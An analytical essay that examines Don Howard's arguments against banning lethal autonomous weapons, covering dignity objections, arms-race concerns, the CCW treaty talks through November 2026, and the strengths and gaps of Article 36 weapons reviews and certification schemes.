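Diplomats haven't settled this disagreement. A statement by Human Rights Watch (2025) discusses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states were then considering in Geneva. "Context-appropriate" allows for the difference between a tank on an open road and a man in a market, but it also gives a reluctant government wide discretion over what counts as appropriate. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a roboticist who once flew fighters for the US Navy, raises an alternative closer to Howard's approach, in which people certify the weapon beforehand.

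### If the machines really were better

The objections so far would lose much of their force if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The argument from dignity would not.

Robert Sparrow puts the objection most carefully in *Robots and Respect*. He concedes that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted domains, is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still thinks something is wrong with such targeting. He argues that even in war, an attacker owes the enemy a minimal kind of respect. This respect requires a relationship between persons, in which somebody has considered this enemy and decided that they are a legitimate target. That relationship is missing when a machine chooses the target.

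Asaro reaches a similar conclusion through human rights law. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has weighed the decision, so states have a duty not to delegate it. He would spend the research money on helping people make better decisions, which resembles giving a soldier Arkin's software.

ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes an older Kantian version of the argument from Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn: programming a machine to kill treats a rational being as a mere object. But much accepted warfare seems to do the same. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the people there, and Howard observes that bombardiers and artillery officers know their targets far less well than drone operators do. Heller (2023) makes this kind of objection and accuses critics of relying on a flattering picture of human soldiers. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic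 reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that Heller has inverted the argument. Critics say that the weapons are bad in themselves, which doesn't commit them to saying that human killers are good.

That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain the case of the artillery crew. Sparrow's view handles that case better, because an officer decided to attack that place at that moment. But his view has trouble with Brimstone, because a pilot also decides to attack whatever tanks are on the road. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes the general difficulty, which is that nobody has found a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity.

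Howard does not discuss dignity in Dakota Digital Review, but he implies an answer when he says that the goal of international law is to minimise the death and suffering of war. If that is the only goal, a weapon that kills fewer innocent people is better, and respect for the enemy matters only when it saves lives. But campaigners who appeal to dignity deny that this is the only goal, so Howard has assumed the point in dispute. His opponents face a difficulty too. If a machine would kill five civilians in a village where soldiers would kill ten, anyone who still prefers the soldiers has to explain why human judgement justifies five more deaths. Dignity could reasonably decide the matter when the difference in accuracy is small, but it is hard to see how it could when the difference is large.

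The argument also has a legal form, and Howard's preferred mechanism, the Article 36 review, might work against him here. Under the Martens Clause, which appears in Additional Protocol I, people in cases not covered by treaties remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch thinks autonomous weapons violate both. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted. But in an Article 36 review, a state must determine whether the Protocol or any other rule of international law would prohibit the weapon. A reviewer who reads the Martens Clause broadly could reject even a perfectly accurate robot for reasons of dignity.

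O'Connell, Howard's Notre Dame colleague, argues for a ban from natural law and contrasts two perspectives. One, shaped by realist political theory, seeks military superiority, and she thinks it helps explain why China, Russia and the United States have together opposed a ban. The other treats law as an alternative to force. Howard also wants law to govern these weapons, but he sees the great powers' refusal to accept a ban as a limit on what law can do, while O'Connell sees it as part of what law exists to restrain.

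### Arms races and cheap copies

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter was mainly about an arms race. Autonomous weapons don't need the rare materials and huge factories that nuclear weapons do, so the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Once major powers mass-produced them, the weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords.

Howard compares a machine with a soldier on the same mission, but this comparison can't measure the danger, because the number of missions may change. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 10 of them. A machine with half that error rate would wrongly kill civilians in only 5 of 100 attacks. But if it is so cheap and safe for its owner that the army launches 300 attacks, it would wrongly kill civilians in 15. In *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots*, Wallach complains more generally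 that defenders of these weapons consider their benefits one at a time and ignore how the weapons would change the conduct of war. Howard takes much of his approach to machine morality from Wallach but doesn't adopt this complaint.

Howard and Human Rights Watch draw different conclusions from the lower risk to a country's own troops. Howard counts it as a moral gain and hopes it will make governments readier to stop a genocide, while Human Rights Watch warns of a lower threshold for going to war. Both effects follow from the reduced risk, and which is larger depends on which wars governments would then choose to fight. The record of recent decades doesn't suggest that most of them would be fought to protect people from atrocities.

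Howard accepts that bad actors could misuse the technology and says that autonomous weapons call for more vigilance than others. His remedy is legal review, but a warlord will not carry out a legal review or obey a ban. A ban could still keep large manufacturers from producing the weapons he would otherwise buy or copy, though that was a more realistic hope in 2015. By 2026 the US defence secretary was promoting an autonomous warfare command, according to *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The arms race the letter was meant to prevent has started, so the argument now supports limiting the weapons' spread more than preventing the race.

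### Arkin's moratorium

Howard relies heavily on Arkin, but Arkin is more cautious about policy. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria on the weapons. Arkin endorsed a moratorium that year so that the technology could meet international standards before anyone considered deploying it. He opposed a permanent ban as premature, and argued against one in a printed exchange with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch. Vardi's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* introduced the exchange.

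Howard and Arkin would both eventually allow autonomous weapons that perform well enough. Arkin supports a moratorium, under which no state fields the weapons until they meet the standard. Howard's plan has no such pause, and he expects each state to certify its own weapons. Arkin's position follows more naturally from the argument they share, because there was little evidence that the machines could outperform soldiers.

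### What campaigners ask for now

Campaigners still use the word "ban", as in the title of the editorial in Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), but their proposal has become more detailed. The notice for a May 2025 event, *A hazard to human rights* (2025), describes a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that target people and those that do not allow meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, Amnesty International and the campaigners each sent a speaker to the event.

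The Red Cross had recommended much the same structure in 2021. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and to limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. In October 2023 its president joined the UN Secretary-General in asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

Campaigners have also lost patience with the CCW, where discussion has centred on military, legal and technological questions. Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the UN General Assembly, whose meeting in May 2025 was attended by at least two dozen states outside the CCW.

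Howard's claim that the campaign is in retreat doesn't fit these demands well. In 2018 Human Rights Watch described a requirement of meaningful human control as "effectively equivalent" to a ban on weapons without it. The prohibition on targeting people goes further, since it would apply even when an operator has good control. His complaint about vagueness still applies to the control requirement, at least until a treaty defines how much control is enough. His question about offensive and defensive weapons no longer matters much, because the new distinction depends on the target.

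Howard and the campaigners are closer than their slogans suggest on weapons like Brimstone, which attack vehicles within a limited area, since campaigners would regulate many of these and Howard would review them. They still disagree sharply about robot soldiers and checkpoint sentries. Howard can fairly object that banning these machines gives up any lives they might save, because the misconduct he wants machines to prevent is mostly against people. But these machines also have the hardest task in telling lawful targets from other people, and nobody has yet shown that they would do better than a soldier.

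## What would Howard put in place of a ban, and could it work?

Howard also objects to a ban on practical grounds. He writes in Dakota Digital Review that it was "obvious from the start" that the major powers would never accept one, and that campaigners wasted nine years of talks in Geneva by insisting on it. He says support came mainly from countries with little prospect of building or using such weapons. The United States had repeatedly refused a ban, and in December 2021 its representative in Geneva, Josh Dorosin, refused again and suggested a non-binding code of conduct.

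### The talks up to November 2026

Support for a treaty is now broader than Howard's description suggests. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. With so few countries opposing or abstaining, the majority must have included many that make advanced weapons.

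The United States voted for a more modest General Assembly resolution in 2024, so its position has hardened. China and India were not among the five opponents, but neither is a firm supporter of a treaty. China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban might not affect any weapon it wants. Its definition requires, among other things, that nobody can stop the machine once it has started. India voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023 and has called a treaty premature.

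The General Assembly can only urge the CCW to act, and the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The CCW's expert group had spent three years drafting possible elements of an instrument. Drafts from 2025 included prohibitions on weapons that could not comply with the laws of war, and provisions on human control, testing and legal review. The group adopted a much weaker report in September 2026, after the United States and Russia had gradually diluted the text.

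The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft treaty by 2028. A clear majority backed the idea, and some states wanted to finish in one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference's text was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, without settling whether it will be binding.

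Howard therefore predicted the result correctly, at least for the United States and Russia. His explanation is weaker, because the proposal that failed in November was for negotiations, and supporting it didn't require accepting a total ban. Under one version of the draft, a new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, which is close to what Howard wants, but that version failed too.

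Howard also says that diplomats should have been discussing Article 36 instead of a ban, but they discussed both. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper on weapons reviews to the expert group in 2017, and in 2019 CCW states endorsed guiding principles that included the duty to review new weapons. Six countries, including the United States, proposed good practices for reviews in 2022. The insistence on a ban may still have used up time and goodwill.

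### Treaties without the major powers

Campaigners reply that a treaty can change conduct even if the major powers stay out. When talks in the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, willing states negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997. Another group began a similar process in Oslo that produced a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty, but the legal trade in landmines still almost stopped, and the United States has used hardly any since 1991.

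Something similar could happen with autonomous weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He expects their decision to depend on what the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce.

The precedents look weaker than they did when Howard wrote. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. These treaties seem to work best at restraining governments that don't feel seriously threatened. Armies also expect far more from autonomous weapons than they did from landmines. A treaty among willing states could limit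 exports and stigmatize machines that hunt people, but it probably wouldn't stop the countries that are building the most advanced ones.

Howard himself cites landmines and cluster munitions as cases in which existing law let critics challenge states to prove that their weapons were lawful. But the critics campaigned for separate bans on these weapons rather than relying on legal reviews to get rid of them.

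### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state to consider whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve it for some uses and forbid others. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer might allow against empty buildings and vehicles but not against people.

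The duty to review a weapon begins when a state first studies it and continues through development and purchase. A country that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. The reviewer considers how the army normally expects to use the weapon, but doesn't have to rule out every possible misuse.

Article 36 also covers equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects an army's ability to attack. Buchan thinks this includes Lavender, the Israeli software that marks people as suspected militants for human analysts to check. Howard's approach has an advantage here, because a ban on autonomous weapons could miss software that recommends targets to people.

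But the review covers only whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether it is wise or moral, or whether it would behave better than the average soldier, which is Howard's own test. A machine could pass the review and still bring none of the moral gains he hopes for. Buchan also rejects the broad reading of the Martens Clause, so on his view a reviewer could not refuse an accurate robot simply because it offends the public conscience.

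The treaty has almost no rules on how to conduct the review. A state can use a standing committee or a single official, and no outside body checks the result.

### Howard's scheme

Howard wants to fill these gaps in four steps:

1. A Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW writes detailed specifications. These would say how well a weapon must distinguish lawful targets, judge proportionality, recognise fighters who are *hors de combat* and detect protected emblems such as the red cross.
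2. Experts also agree on test procedures. Developers demonstrate the weapon in realistic scenarios and keep its sensors and software secret.
3. Each state certifies that its own weapons comply.
4. States file their certificates with the UN, the International Committee of the Red Cross or some other international body.

The first step faces the same obstacle as a treaty, because the CCW's expert groups also need consensus. Voluntary specifications might still be easier to agree on, since the United States and Russia say they prefer guidelines. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI that encouraged legal reviews, and more than fifty governments endorsed it. Russia, China and India did not, so it has been hard to get the rivals whose restraint would matter most to accept even voluntary rules.

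Howard's model for the second step is the testing of control systems in airliners and factories. He expects developers to cooperate because they already show off their weapons in videos and at arms fairs. But companies choose what to show there, while a useful test has to look for failures, which armies most want to hide. An enemy that learns a weapon mistakes a certain paint pattern for a bus will paint its tanks that way. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect because aviation regulators can inspect the design, and airliners rarely face anyone trying to fool their sensors.

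Howard accepts that states won't open their designs to one another, which makes his tests a realistic compromise. The tests would work best if independent experts with security clearance chose the scenarios and saw all the results, even if the public didn't see them. Howard leaves certification to each state and doesn't propose a panel of such experts.

### A missile and a sentry

Howard says the specifications should depend on what a weapon does. Brimstone only has to tell tanks from other vehicles, so it would face an easier test than a checkpoint sentry, which has to judge people.

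Testing Brimstone for this task is fairly straightforward. Engineers can put tanks, buses and lorries on a range, vary the light, smoke and camouflage, and count the mistakes. The person who releases the missile meets much of the remaining legal requirements by choosing an area where any tank is likely to be hostile and few civilians are nearby. A reviewer could approve the missile only for use in such areas. Civilians could still enter the area after launch, so a short flight time and a small area matter as much as good recognition.

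The sentry's specification is hard even to write. The British organisation Article 36 argued in 2019 that software can't adequately capture legal categories such as "direct participation in hostilities" or *hors de combat*. Detecting a gun, even in combination with clothing, gestures and location, isn't enough to establish that someone is a lawful target. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, and an unconscious soldier may lie as still as a sniper. When there is doubt, the law presumes a person is protected.

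Testing would be difficult too. If a sentry makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. At a checkpoint that 500 cars pass each day, an error rate just under 1% could produce nearly five wrong decisions a day. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials, and actors in a test may not behave like a frightened family.

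An army could make the sentry's task easier by clearing everyone out of an area and treating anyone who enters as hostile. Article 36 warns that this reverses the legal presumption, because people inside would have to show that they were not targets. Under such a rule, a sentry on a closed border might do very well in tests and still shoot a refugee.

A serious review would therefore probably approve Brimstone with conditions, and either reject the checkpoint sentry or require a person to authorise each shot. Howard's scheme could be quite strict if reviewers applied it honestly.

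### Weaknesses Howard concedes

Howard acknowledges that some reviews are perfunctory and that states can avoid them by describing a new weapon as a small modification. His example is the B61-12, an American nuclear bomb with a new tail assembly that steers it. Critics call it a new weapon, but the United States says it is a modified old one. Autonomous weapons make such evasion easier, because a software update could let an existing drone choose targets without changing its appearance.

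He also admits that few states say they carry out reviews regularly. Cochrane (2020), in *Conducting Article 36 Legal Reviews for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, found eight countries with review mechanisms, using a list from 2006. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20, although more than 170 states have accepted the duty. Some may review weapons in secret, but most appear to ignore the duty, which undermines Howard's claim that wide ratification makes Article 36 a strong foundation.

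Public filing would help a little by showing which states had filed nothing, but it would not show how thoroughly a state had tested a weapon before filing its certificate. Howard points to a 2017 report in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) advised states to begin reviews early, give military lawyers technical training and share good practices. These are sensible improvements, but a state that wants a lenient review can ignore them.

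Another objection, made in a 2016 briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, is that autonomous weapons would transform warfare as a whole, and that judging them one at a time would miss this. Ten weapons might each pass review, but together they could let a government start a war with little risk to its own troops, or let two armies' machines escalate a clash before anyone could intervene. Article 36 does cover new methods of warfare, and Buchan says that attacking with swarms of AI drones is one. But a national reviewer's mandate is to decide whether a method is lawful, not whether the world would be safer without it. Howard says that a new scheme would have to address the objection explicitly, but he doesn't explain how.

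### Countries outside the Protocol

Howard wrongly writes that apart from the United States "every other major nation" has ratified Protocol I, including China, Russia and "all NATO member states". Turkey, a NATO member, has neither signed nor ratified it. India and Israel have not ratified it either, and Pakistan and Iran have signed but not ratified it, as Howard correctly notes.

The mistake matters because several of these countries are important makers of drones and autonomous weapons. Israel makes the Harpy. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. UN experts said in 2021 that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya, but it is still unclear whether it selected any targets there by itself. Iran has supplied Russia with large numbers of attack drones.

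These countries may still have a narrower duty. The Geneva Conventions themselves, which every state has accepted, require governments to "respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan thinks this obliges states to review weapons before using them in combat, but not at the earlier stages that Article 36 covers. He knows of only two countries outside the Protocol that carry out reviews, Israel and the United States.

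The United States conducts legal reviews of new weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds countries that haven't ratified it. Each military service has its own rules for these reviews, which cover weapons and weapon systems but not methods of warfare. For autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

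On paper, this is stricter than Article 36. But an administration can change its own policy much more easily than it can leave a treaty, and the waiver is available when the pressure to field an untested weapon is greatest.

### Weapons that change after approval

Article 36 suits a weapon that stays the same after its review, such as a rifle or an artillery shell, but software may change. Developers can update a drone's target recognition every few weeks, and a machine that learns in the field can change without an update.

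Buchan proposes that a state should repeat the review whenever there is a "material change". Software that passively defends a network would need a new review if it gained the ability to attack the enemy's computers, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects the view of some states and scholars that reviews should continue throughout a system's life. Under Australia's 2024 guide, the review of an autonomous weapon does continue in this way, from its inception through its years in service.

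Australia's approach seems safer for learning systems. An engineer can see that a drone has become lighter, but a small change in a neural network may make it worse at recognising children without affecting anything else. Someone has to keep testing the weapon to find out whether there has been a material change. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this by requiring new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. A simpler precaution would be to prevent weapons from learning in the field and to repeat the full set of tests before each update.

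Howard doesn't say when a certificate should expire. His scheme needs a rule for this more than most, because he wants machines to acquire moral habits through learning, and a machine that keeps learning after certification may no longer behave as it did when it was certified.

Buchan also points out that a system's good test results may be partly luck if nobody can explain why it distinguishes civilians from combatants. The system may have learned from biased or incomplete data, and an enemy could hack it or disguise a school bus as a military vehicle. He says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control at all times, or reject it.

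A strict review could therefore impose the human control that campaigners want. Howard cites Cochrane's article as an encouraging example of work on Article 36, but Cochrane proposes meaningful human control, a concept Howard calls muddled, as the standard for reviews. In Cochrane's version, operators must be able to understand the weapon, get feedback on what it is doing, and switch it on and off by clear procedures. These requirements are narrower than what campaigners ask for, but a reviewer can check whether a weapon meets them.

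### Ethics in the laboratory

Howard has also proposed changes to the way weapons research begins. In a 2014 op-ed for InsideSources, he praised a report from the US National Research Council and the National Academy of Engineering on the ethics of military technology. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had paid for it. The report recommended that an agency's leaders publicly commit to dealing with ethical, legal and social issues and make someone accountable for them. Staff would screen new projects, consult the public and watch for problems during the work. Managers would receive regular training, and the agency would draw on outside experts.

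Notre Dame's Reilly Center held a two-day workshop on how to put this into practice, and DARPA's deputy director took part. According to Howard, participants thought attention to ethics would improve weapons research as well as prevent mistakes such as Total Information Awareness. That DARPA programme was meant to search vast amounts of personal data for terrorists, and Congress stopped funding it in 2003 after a public outcry.

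Howard took the idea further at an October 2017 conference in Rome. His abstract, on the University of Notre Dame's conference page, asks which civic virtues a community of weapons developers needs to function well. He draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*, but extends her approach from individuals to groups. He suggests that an organisation's moral responsibilities are more than the sum of its members' responsibilities. Decent engineers can still build something terrible together if each assumes that someone else is checking it, so the organisation has to be designed to notice and act on moral problems.

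This fits well with Article 36, which applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon. An engineer who raises a problem at that stage can change the design, while a lawyer who sees the finished weapon may be under great pressure to approve it. But the 2014 report only made recommendations, and an agency that exists to create new weapons has an interest in deciding that its projects are ethical. In his op-ed, Howard is enthusiastic about DARPA's intentions but doesn't say who could stop a project the agency wanted to continue.
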